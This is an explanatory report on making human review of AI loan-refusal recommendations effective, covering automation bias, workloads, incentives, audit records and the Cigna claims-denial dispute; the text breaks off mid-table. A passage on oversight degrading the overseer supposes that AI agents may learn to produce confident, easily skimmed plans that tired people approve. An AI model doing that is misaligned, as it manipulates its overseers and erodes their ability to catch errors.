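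The researchers estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan and would have earned 12,109 if the lender had followed the AI. Officers added more value when their notes contained information that the AI lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments. They added less when they asked for documents that the AI had already processed, which the researchers interpret as a sign of algorithm aversion. The officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. The profit under the AI's terms is hypothetical. The data also contain no rejected applications, so the study can't show how well the officers treated people they refused.

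EU reviewers still need the documents because they must consider all the relevant data, and because a payslip may reveal a mistake in the model's input. But the Chinese results suggest that a phone call about an unexplained gap in earnings may be a better use of ten minutes than recalculating a debt ratio.

Explaining the model's recommendation can help reviewers decide where to look. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Those who saw them did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree about, especially where the factors seemed to contradict each other. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports another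 field experiment, at an Asian microloan company, in which evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the case and an explanation from the machine.

Some errors remain hard to spot even with the evidence on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. They caught 82% of slips such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a correct figure. A loan reviewer would probably notice that the form shows €2,300 and the payslip €3,200. She is more likely to miss that the model has treated a regular bonus as a one-off payment, unless the bank has taught her its rule on bonuses and displays it next to the figure.

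### Who may override without permission

Half of the participants in *Bias in the Loop* had to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half did and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy hardly differed, because they also raised fewer false alarms. In lending, though, a missed error means a sound applicant goes without a loan. If a bank makes its reviewers do more work to override a refusal than to confirm one, it should expect them to let some errors pass.

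Some evidence suggests that lenders can safely give staff more freedom. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Costello and others (2020), who let half of a group of trade-credit lenders depart further from a machine's recommendations. Credit risk fell more for the lenders with the extra discretion. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* reports that giving a human banker the final say at a large European savings bank did not lower the quality of the AI's investment advice.

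However, Lu found that excessive disagreement with the algorithm made loan decisions worse, and the Joint Research Centre's participants sometimes overrode a fair AI to suit their own preferences. The bank can deal with both problems after the decision. An override would take effect at once, and a second officer would later reread a random sample of overrides and a sample of confirmed refusals. If the officer reread only the overrides, reviewers would learn that they can avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the model. For very large loans the bank may want two signatures, but it should then require them for refusals too.

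The Joint Research Centre interviewed professionals after its experiment, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. "Override if a document contradicts the data the model used" is a helpful instruction, but "Override only in exceptional cases" is not, because it sets how often the reviewer should disagree before she has read anything.

### Nine minutes or ninety seconds

A reviewer who gets 200 cases in a 30-hour week has nine minutes for each. If recommended refusals rose to 6,000 a week and the bank hired nobody, each of its five reviewers would get 1,200 cases and have only 90 seconds for each. To keep nine minutes per case, the bank would need 30 reviewers.

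If a reviewer has 90 seconds per file and takes 15 to open it and 30 to record a decision with a reason, she has 45 seconds left to read the application, a payslip and several months of bank statements. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later screens, where they had to check one number in one table. No training would enable a reviewer to consider all the relevant data in 45 seconds.

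Nine minutes per case may also be too few. Suppose a trial shows that a careful review takes six minutes for an employee and 25 for a self-employed applicant, and that one applicant in five is self-employed. The average is then 9.8 minutes, so a reviewer can handle only 183 cases a week, fewer than the bank's quota of 200. The bank should measure how long careful reviews take and set the quota accordingly.

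Time pressure and fatigue can reduce the quality of review even when the average time per case looks adequate. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value during the busiest hours of the day and on working days around public holidays. A reviewer who averages nine minutes per case may have only four on the Monday after a holiday. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks.

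### Targets and penalties

A bank can give reviewers full authority to override and still discourage them from using it. Suppose a reviewer has a target of 200 files a week and finds ten unsound refusals. If each override takes nine extra minutes, for a form and a call to a manager, she reviews ten fewer files and misses the target, while a colleague who confirms everything meets it easily.

Penalties for bad overrides can do even more damage. Suppose the bank counts a default against the reviewer who approved the loan. If she overrides ten refusals a week for 48 weeks and 4% of those borrowers default, she ends the year with about 19 defaults counted against her. A colleague who never overrides has none, however many good applicants he turned away, because an applicant without a loan cannot default on it. Any sensible reviewer would soon stop overriding, even though no bank policy forbids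 it.

Such pressures were strong at the Chinese lender, which used the number of approved loans as a key measure of performance and displayed everyone's progress in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. When officers lagged behind their colleagues, the value they added fell by about 0.7% of the amount lent. A target for completed files would instead reward whichever decision was quicker.

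From July 2024 the lender gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on those loans. Officers then made better use of what they learned about borrowers' business prospects and families. But fatigue, algorithm aversion and lagging behind colleagues also had stronger effects. A bonus may also have no effect. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants extra pay for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and accuracy did not improve.

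It would be fairer to judge reviewers on the sample of overrides and confirmations that the second officer rereads. A reviewer would then lose credit for wrongly confirming a refusal as well as for wrongly overriding one. Mitchell and colleagues also advise that nobody who benefits from approving an AI's output should oversee it. At the bank, that would rule out a reviewer whose bonus depends on how fast the department clears its queue.

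### Green's critique and the replies to it

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that governments should rely on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

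For example, if part-time workers complained about their low scores, the bank could point to its five reviewers instead of correcting the model. If newspapers reported a mistaken refusal, the bank could blame the reviewer who had confirmed it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. A private bank has no equivalent of public approval, but it could test its reviewers on old files before launching a model.

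The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports Green, since the professionals did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The lending studies count against the broader claim that people cannot review AI outputs effectively, because some loan officers improved on the algorithm when they had useful information and a workable process. An important question is whether reviewers fail because of limitations that no design can overcome or because organisations design reviews badly.

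In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and tries to design institutions that allow for this. He borrows from democratic government, which limits officials' power because they may be incompetent or have bad incentives. His six principles include making overseers justify their decisions, giving them limited terms and having several people decide together. The bank could apply this by rotating reviewers and having a second officer reread some of their decisions. Such measures may not be enough, since Uber's two-person rule did not convince the Amsterdam appeal court.

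In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues instead ask when oversight works. They argue that an overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The legal requirements of authority and competence cover much of the first two conditions. A reviewer who meets those requirements may still fail because she is exhausted by late afternoon or mainly wants to clear her queue.

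These conditions are hard to verify. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is difficult to tell whether automation bias has distorted a decision when the correct outcome is uncertain, as it often is in questions of fairness. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only viable way to prove the bias.

Both replies concede much to Green, because they treat human oversight as a safeguard only under certain conditions. A bank that gives its reviewers 90 seconds a case does not meet those conditions. It should either hire more reviewers, or stop counting the review as a safeguard and correct or withdraw the model. The second option is roughly what Green wants.

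### Reviewers who lose the skill

Even a well-designed review may get worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise an AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

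Mitchell and colleagues believe that AI agents make the problem worse. An agent may carry out dozens of steps faster than anyone can follow, and ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept, which would make it harder to oversee.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while it is still working. It also argues that better explanations are unlikely to be enough, because assessing an explanation requires the same skills that the user is losing.

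Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers' accounts of their own work and from studies of chatbot users. The effect may be weaker for the bank's reviewers, who get a single recommendation per file from a statistical model. But a reviewer who joins the bank in 2027 and has never decided a loan application unaided has no earlier skill to rely on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The blind queue would provide some of that practice, since each reviewer would decide 40 files a week before seeing the model's recommendation.

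## Recording each review

The blind queue is useful as evidence only if the bank stores what each reviewer decided before she saw the model's recommendation. The rest of her work needs a record too, since nobody can reconstruct a nine-minute review from memory two years later. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to record how a person took part in a decision (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making). The ICO says the person must take part before the organisation applies the decision, and it does not accept occasional spot checks, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. It does not list what the record should contain, so the bank has to choose the fields itself.

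### A complete record

The record below concerns an applicant in the blind queue.

| Field | Entry | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Case and model | Application 58213, credit model version 4.3 | Which applicant and which model the review concerned |
| Input as shown | Net income €2,300 a month, two missed payments in 2025, loan of €9,000 over 48 months | What data the reviewer had on her screen |
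| Output as shown | Score 409, cut-off 422, refusal recommended | What she accepted, changed or rejected |
| Explanation displayed | Low income and missed payments; €400 more a month would have led to approval | What she knew about the basis of the recommendation |
| Reviewer and authority | Marta Keller, credit officer, may approve up to €25,000 alone, trained on version 4.3 | Who decided, and that she had the power to change the result that day |
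| Times, 14 October 2026 | File displayed 10:42:07, recommendation displayed 10:49:32, decision 10:52:48 | The order of events and the longest the review can have lasted |
| Documents opened | Application form, two payslips, three bank statements | That the evidence was on her screen |
| Judgement before seeing the output | Approve, 10:49:31 | That she reached a view without the recommendation |
| Outcome | Recommendation rejected, loan approved | That she departed from the model |
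| Reason | Code: document contradicts model's data. Text: "Both payslips show €3,200 net, not €2,300. Statements agree." | That someone noticed a fact specific to this file |
| Final decision | Loan offer sent 15 October 2026, 09:05 | That the bank followed her decision |

The bank should store the input as Keller saw it, not just a link to the applicant's current data. After she finds the mistake, a colleague will correct the income to €3,200. An auditor who followed a link in 2028 would find the corrected figure beside a recommended refusal, and Keller's reason would describe an error no longer in the data.

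Her authority also needs to be recorded at the time, because the staff directory in 2028 will show the job she has then. An organisational chart is no substitute for that record, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article lists better evidence, such as the named reviewer, her authority to decide and the route for escalating a case.

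Some fields prove less than they seem to. Keller may have opened the payslips without reading them, and the times do not show how much of the ten minutes and 41 seconds she spent working. But the fields can confirm or contradict one another. If she had cited the payslips without opening them, comparing the two fields would show it. In the bank's ordinary queue, the field for a prior judgement would be empty.

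The outcome field needs four values. A reviewer can accept the recommendation, change it (for instance by offering a smaller loan), reject it as Keller did, or escalate the case to a senior officer. Escalation should require a reason and lead to a second record, or reviewers may use it to avoid deciding. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines alerts that advised doctors on treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors had to give a reason to override an alert but not to postpone it until the next visit, and they postponed 14.6% of alerts. The researchers think some doctors may have been short of time and others may have postponed alerts to avoid giving a reason.

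The final decision is a separate field because someone may reverse the reviewer's decision. If managers undid 60 of Keller's 100 overrides, the outcome fields alone would overstate her influence, since they would show all 100 overrides when only 40 stood.

Canada's government already asks its departments about some of these fields. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire on automated decision systems that covers audit trails as part of procedural fairness. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* contains the department's answers about a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits, so that officials can close those unlikely to change a payment. The department answered that its audit trail identified the system version behind each decision and that it had a process for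 logging overrides. However, the trail did not show who an authorised decision-maker was, so an outsider could count the overrides but could not tell from the trail whether authorised people had made them. The questionnaire also had no question about what officials had read before deciding.

When an applicant requests human intervention after a solely automated decision, the same fields can record the review, with one more for any new information the applicant supplies. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends recording how the reviewer assessed the decision and analysing the results, since frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system.

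### A thin record

If the bank's software stored only a name, a date and a status, Keller's review would look like this:

> M. Keller, 14 October 2026, approved

An applicant, auditor or judge could not use it to answer any of these questions:

- Which application and which version of the model did the review concern?
- What did the model recommend, and what explanation did Keller see?
- Did she approve the loan or the recommended refusal?
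- Did she have the power to decide otherwise?
- Which documents did she open?
- Did she decide before the letter went out, or later the same day?
- Did she form a view before she saw the score?
- Why did she decide as she did?
- Did the bank follow her decision?

The ambiguity of "approved" is the most awkward for the bank. The word could mean that Keller approved the loan, which would be an override, or that she approved the refusal, which would be a confirmation. The bank cannot even calculate its override rate from such records.

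US drug regulation has dealt with this ambiguity since 1997. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), sets the conditions on which the Food and Drug Administration accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Each signature must belong to only one person, and companies must link it to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means.

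Part 11 does not apply to bank loans, but the bank could use its approach. Keller would sign the statement "I have considered the application and documents and reject the recommended refusal". A clerk who had only checked that the file was complete would sign a different statement. To deter falsification, Part 11 also requires written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures. A reviewer can still sign an untrue statement, but he will find it harder to argue later that he only meant to acknowledge receiving the file.

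### Fixed codes and free text

A reviewer can choose a reason from a list or write her own. Hospitals offer evidence on both methods because their prescribing software has long prompted doctors for reasons. Most of that software uses fixed rules rather than AI, but the doctors face the same choice between a careful answer and a quick one.

Codes can work well for simple facts. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field* (2023), Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues checked 350 antibiotic prescriptions at a US medical centre that required doctors to state which infection they were treating. Doctors could tick a box or write under "other". Their entries matched the patients' notes in 92.5% of cases. In half of the 16 outright errors, doctors had ticked "genital tract infection" for a urinary infection, so the centre replaced that code. In another hospital study that the paper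 cites, doctors chose "other" for 41% of orders, usually because the list lacked the right answer.

A reason code that fits every case can't explain a particular decision. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million drug alerts that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals had overridden. The clinicians chose "physician approved override" for 43.3% of them. For another 37.7%, they chose an option meaning that they had selected no reason. They wrote free text for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, but the recorded reasons would not have shown this.

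Some codes record an intention, which the organisation can check later. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) looked at US doctors who overrode drug-interaction warnings. In 121 appropriate overrides, the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but patients' records showed monitoring in only 43 of them. The sample came from the doctors who overrode most often, so others may have done better. If a loan reviewer chooses "will ask applicant for missing payslip", the bank can check its records for the request.

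The bank would do best to have reviewers choose from a short list of codes and write one sentence naming the fact that decided the case. The codes let a validator count how often reviewers found wrong income data. The sentence lets anyone check a decision against the file, and it can reveal problems that the list doesn't cover. In Samal and colleagues' study, for example, one doctor used the free-text field to complain that the alert had appeared before the first meeting with the patient.

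### Copied and AI-drafted reasons

Suppose a reviewer gives "Income insufficent for instalments, payslips checked" as the reason for 140 of his 200 refusals in a week. The repeated spelling mistake shows that he pasted the sentence, but it does not prove that he was careless, because many applicants do earn too little. The bank should compare the sentence with the files. If 12 of the 140 applicants were pensioners who had no payslips, he cannot have checked their payslips as he claimed.

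A search for duplicates will miss most reasons drafted by a language model, because the model can word each one differently. Comparing the reason with the other fields works better. A drafting tool that receives only the credit model's output will restate the displayed factors and leave out the phone call in which an applicant explained a gap in earnings. It may also cite a bank statement that the reviewer never opened. A polished paragraph that appears two seconds after the reviewer opens the file is also suspicious. Judging by style alone would be unfair to reviewers who naturally write formally.

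These signs become less reliable if the tool can read the whole file. It could then find the €3,200 on the payslip and write Keller's reason without her. The bank would have to rely more on what she did before the draft appeared, such as the documents she opened and the judgement she recorded.

A bank that lets reviewers use AI drafting tools should store the draft, the tool's version and the reviewer's edits. If the reviewer doesn't edit the draft, it proves only that she accepted a second AI output. If she typed "payslip 3200 not 2300" and the tool turned her note into a sentence, the bank should keep the note because it is better evidence than the sentence.

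### Whether to require reasons for agreement

If reviewers have to give a reason only when they override the AI's output, agreeing becomes the easier choice. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes a medical trial that used the same effect deliberately. Doctors who ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that did not call for one had to write a justification, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. If they left the field blank, the software inserted "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Doctors who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

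A pilot study with the same rule, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that the larger trial cut inappropriate prescribing by seven percentage points relative to the comparison group. Part of the effect may have come from doctors knowing that colleagues would read their reasons, so a bank should not expect the same figure. But a bank with this rule would discourage overrides the way the researchers discouraged antibiotic prescriptions.

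If reviewers also had to give reasons for agreeing, 1,000 reasons at 30 seconds each would take the five of them a little over eight of their 150 hours a week. A reviewer who has to explain 190 confirmations will also be tempted to paste the same sentence into all of them.

The requirement is still worthwhile, because careless review mostly harms applicants whose unsound refusals a reviewer confirmed. A reviewer who agrees with 198 of 200 recommendations may have good grounds every time, but she needs to record them.

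The bank should use the same form for both decisions, with one code and one sentence. "Payslips confirm €1,450 net; instalment of €410 leaves too little after rent" is no harder to write than Keller's reason for her override. It would also help the bank explain the refusal to the applicant.

### Protecting records from later changes

An applicant's lawyer may suspect that the bank improved its record after the applicant complained. To answer that suspicion, the bank should take all times from a server that reviewers do not control, since a reviewer may be able to change a laptop's clock. It should also add corrections as new entries. If Keller mistyped a figure and corrected it two days later, the record would contain both versions and the time of each. Part 11 likewise requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail in which changes do not obscure earlier information.

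Write-once storage enforces this rule by preventing anyone from altering or deleting an entry before a set date. Its protection depends on the settings, because some products let a senior administrator lift the lock. An outsider would have to inspect those settings or trust the bank's account of them.

A hash chain lets outsiders check whether entries have been changed. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code called a digest. Each entry in the chain includes the digest of the previous entry, so changing an old entry also changes the digests that follow. Systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, whose digests are usually written as 64 characters.

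A much simpler rule can show how the chain works. It adds the case number, the time without its colon, 1 for a confirmation or 2 for an override, and seven times the previous digest, then keeps the last four digits as the new digest.

| Entry | Case | Time | Decision | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4417 | 10:51 | Confirmation (1) | 0000 | 5469 |
| 2 | 4418 | 11:02 | Override (2) | 5469 | 3805 |
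| 3 | 4419 | 11:10 | Confirmation (1) | 3805 | 2165 |

Suppose someone later changes the time in entry 1 to 10:58 to make a hasty review look longer. Its digest becomes 5476, which no longer matches the 5469 stored in entry 2. The forger could recalculate the whole chain, which would then look consistent but end in 2508 instead of 2165. The bank therefore needs to send the latest digest outside its own control at regular intervals, for example to its external auditor every evening. If the auditor had received 2165 that day, the mismatch with 2508 would reveal the forgery.

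The simple rule is easy to cheat, because someone can add one to the time and subtract one from the case number without changing the digest. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same digest.

A hash chain can prove that a record is unchanged since the auditor received the digest, but not that the record was true in the first place or that anyone thought about the case. If a reviewer pressed "confirm" every nine minutes without looking at the cases, the resulting records would still pass verification. The chain also cannot reveal a review that the software never recorded, so the bank should check that every refusal letter has a matching entry.

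### How long to keep the records

Three retention rules seem to conflict. The table applies them to a refusal sent on 18 January 2028, assuming that the AI Act covers the model and that the model generated its log that day.

| Rule | What it covers | Period | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Automatic logs under the deployer's control | At least six months | 18 July 2028 |
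| Regulation B (US) | Consumer credit applications and recorded information used to evaluate them | 25 months after notifying the applicant | 18 February 2030 |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | All personal data | No longer than necessary for the purpose | No minimum period |

The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to logs, not to the bank's separate review records. Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for providers. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules, so the bank should not treat it as a recommended deletion date.

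Regulation B is stricter. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, lenders must keep any written or recorded information they used in evaluating a consumer's application for 25 months. The usual period for business credit is 12 months. A lender that learns it is under investigation, or receives notice of a lawsuit, must keep the records until the matter ends.

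Human review can increase the records a US lender has to keep. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows a lender that decides mechanically, using only the data entered into its system, to keep just those data. A lender whose reviewers also read payslips probably cannot do this, because the payslips and the reviewers' notes helped determine the decision.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so a bank with a good reason can keep records longer than either minimum. The hypothetical EU bank cannot use Regulation B as that reason, because the regulation generally does not apply to lending outside the United States, and a legal obligation that justifies processing under the GDPR must come from EU or member state law. If the group also lends in the US, it should apply Regulation B's 25-month period only to its US applicants.

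The EU bank needs its records to answer disputes about whether a review took place, so the time limit for legal claims is a sensible guide to how long to keep them. In Germany, the ordinary limit is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it, or should have. For a refusal sent in January 2028, that usually means the end of 2031. The bank should keep the review record and the model's log for that case until then, and write down why it chose this period. If the applicant sues, it should suspend deletion until the case is over.

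The bank can delete some data sooner. The record can refer to the payslip in the loan file instead of containing another copy. Data on every click is also personal data about the reviewer, and the bank rarely needs to keep it for four years. After the deadline, the bank can delete the individual records and keep anonymous totals.

The bank must be able to delete records even though they are protected against alteration. The lock on write-once storage should expire on the planned deletion date. The hash chain should contain only digests, with the records stored separately, so that the bank can delete a record without breaking the chain. Before calculating each digest, the software should add a long random value to the record, and the bank should delete that value along with the record. Otherwise someone could guess the contents of a deleted record and use the digest to confirm the guess.

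## Measuring how long reviewers take and what it shows

Marta Keller's reviewer latency is the ten minutes and 41 seconds between the display of the file and her decision. Her active review time is the part of that period she spent working on the case.

A regulator who asks whether reviewers read their files is asking about active review time. Many systems log only latency, and often log it wrongly. These invented cases show how much logged times can differ from the actual times.

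| What happened | Latency in the log | Active review time |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer read a file for three minutes, went to lunch with it on the screen, and confirmed the refusal on her return | 50 minutes | 3 minutes |
| A reviewer opened a list of 40 files and confirmed them all together two minutes later | 2 minutes for each file | 3 seconds per file at most, on average |
| A reviewer studied the documents in the bank's archive for seven minutes, then opened the review screen to enter his decision | 20 seconds | 7 minutes 20 seconds |
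| A reviewer read a file for six minutes, closed it to wait for a call from the applicant, and reopened it in the afternoon to confirm | 15 seconds, because the software kept only the second opening | 6 minutes 15 seconds |

The bank can correct most of these errors. It can add up the time from every opening of a case and include times from the archive and the phone system. For a batch, it should divide the total time by the number of files and mark each file as part of a batch, since the average doesn't measure the time spent on any single file.

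Idle time is harder to remove. Software can stop the clock when a reviewer has not touched the mouse or keyboard for, say, two minutes, but someone reading a page of accounts may sit still for three. A 30-second cut-off would undercount the time careful readers spend, and a ten-minute one would count breaks as work. The bank should try several cut-offs and see whether its conclusions change.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

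The best-known dispute about review times concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*).

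The claims had gone through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment medically necessary. If it was, Cigna paid automatically. If not, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Like the reviewers at the hypothetical bank, these doctors saw only the cases that software had marked for refusal. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

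One rejected claim was for a $350 vitamin D test. Cigna upheld the denial on appeal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency would have been hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

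ProPublica later attributed the 1.2 seconds to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. The reporters did not explain in either article what started and stopped the clock, or whether the figure was the time for a batch divided by the number of claims in it. In a copy of Rucker and colleagues' article on the North Dakota legislature's website, a counter on the page shows 6,618 possible denials after 5,515 seconds. This is 1.2 claims a second, or 0.83 seconds a claim rather than 1.2. The former doctor's ten seconds for 50 claims would mean 0.2 seconds each.

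The counts of denials are more useful than any of these averages. According to the spreadsheet, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim. Twelve-hour days with no days off would have given her 21 seconds. Anyone with a count of decisions and a calendar can calculate such an upper limit on the average time per decision, without timing data. The calculation here assumes that the former doctors are right that the spreadsheet counted denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

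### Cigna's reply

Before publication, Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. According to ProPublica, Cigna raised four objections after publication, but none concerned the 1.2-second figure.

Cigna says on its website that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. The company describes the software as simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, and says medical directors review claims whose codes do not match. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

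Cigna called the allegation about review times inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that contains both sides' positions, but it offered no other figure. It said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

### What an average of 1.2 seconds would prove

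If the average is right, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Even if the doctors had spent all of that time on a few claims and none on the rest, they could have given five minutes each to at most 1,200 claims, or 0.4%. In general, the share of cases lasting at least *t* seconds cannot exceed the average time in seconds divided by *t* (Markov's inequality). A low enough average therefore shows that reviewers could have read only a small share of cases carefully, but it doesn't show which cases, if any, they did read carefully.

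The same rule, applied to the calendar's upper limit of 9.5 seconds per claim, shows that the busiest medical director could not have spent a full minute on as many as one claim in six. To dispute that conclusion, Cigna would have to challenge the number of claims as well as the 1.2-second figure.

The average review time does not prove that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that it was a cheap way to find claims the company had a right to deny. The average also does not prove that doctors never looked at the codes, since someone who knows the policy on vitamin D tests might recognise a mismatch at a glance. But a doctor who only compares the codes that the software has already compared adds very little. Cigna's list of what its doctors reviewed does not include the patient's medical record, so the real dispute may be whether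 looking at the codes was enough.

### Where the litigation stands

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs for lack of standing. The other three could still claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, and two of them could also claim that it had broken California's unfair competition law. One of the three left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two.

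Later that month the two sides asked the court for short extensions in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may show how it measured the time spent on each claim. Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would apply in October 2026 to represent a class of patients, and the last brief on that request would be due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut. No court appears to have decided how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, or whether that was long enough.

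### The shortest plausible review

To judge whether a review was too short, the bank needs to estimate the shortest plausible time. It can start from reading speed. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 900-word file takes about 3.8 minutes to read, before the reviewer weighs anything or writes a reason. Brysbaert put most adults between 175 and 300 words a minute, and someone reading at 300 needs three minutes.

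Experienced reviewers would object that they do not read every word. A loan officer who has seen 5,000 application forms skips the printed instructions and goes straight to income, rent and existing debts. Many cases also depend on a single field. If the bank does not lend to anyone under 18 and the applicant is 17, a reviewer can confirm the refusal in ten seconds. Cigna defends PxDx similarly, arguing that a mismatch between two codes decides the claim.

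These objections are sound, but they only lower the minimum review time. The bank could count only the words and figures a reviewer must read. A fast reader needs 30 seconds to read 150 of them. The bank should then time careful reviewers on real files, because people read tables of bank transactions differently from prose and skim at different speeds. It will probably find that a single minimum for every file is too long for the 17-year-old's and far too short for a self-employed builder's.

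### Response-time effort

Researchers in educational testing face a similar problem when a test has no consequences for students, because some click through it without reading the questions. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a measure called response-time effort to detect this.

They set a threshold for each question, below which a student could hardly have read it and considered the answer. The threshold depended on length: three seconds for questions under 200 characters, ten seconds for those over 1,000, and five for the rest. An answer at or above its threshold counts as 1 and a faster answer counts as 0. A student's response-time effort (RTE) is the average of these values:

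RTE = answers at or above their thresholds ÷ all answers

A student who takes long enough over 57 of 60 questions scores 0.95. The researchers can also check their time thresholds against the correct answers. If the fast answers are correct about as often as random guesses, the students were probably guessing. The bank has no answer key for its ordinary refusals, so it should set its thresholds low enough that a faster review is very hard to explain as a genuine one.

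### Two reviewers with the same median

Suppose the bank sets a threshold of ten seconds for refusals that depend on one fixed rule, such as the minimum age, 60 seconds for employed applicants and 240 seconds for self-employed applicants. The last two are well below the times that careful reviews took in its trial, which were six minutes for employed applicants and 25 minutes for self-employed applicants. The table gives the active review times, in seconds, of two reviewers who each handled ten files.

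| Type of file | Threshold | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Fixed rule | 10 | 22 | 4 (too fast) |
| Employee | 60 | 240 | 6 (too fast) |
| Employee | 60 | 290 | 340 |
| Employee | 60 | 330 | 360 |
| Employee | 60 | 370 | 410 |
| Employee | 60 | 450 | 430 |
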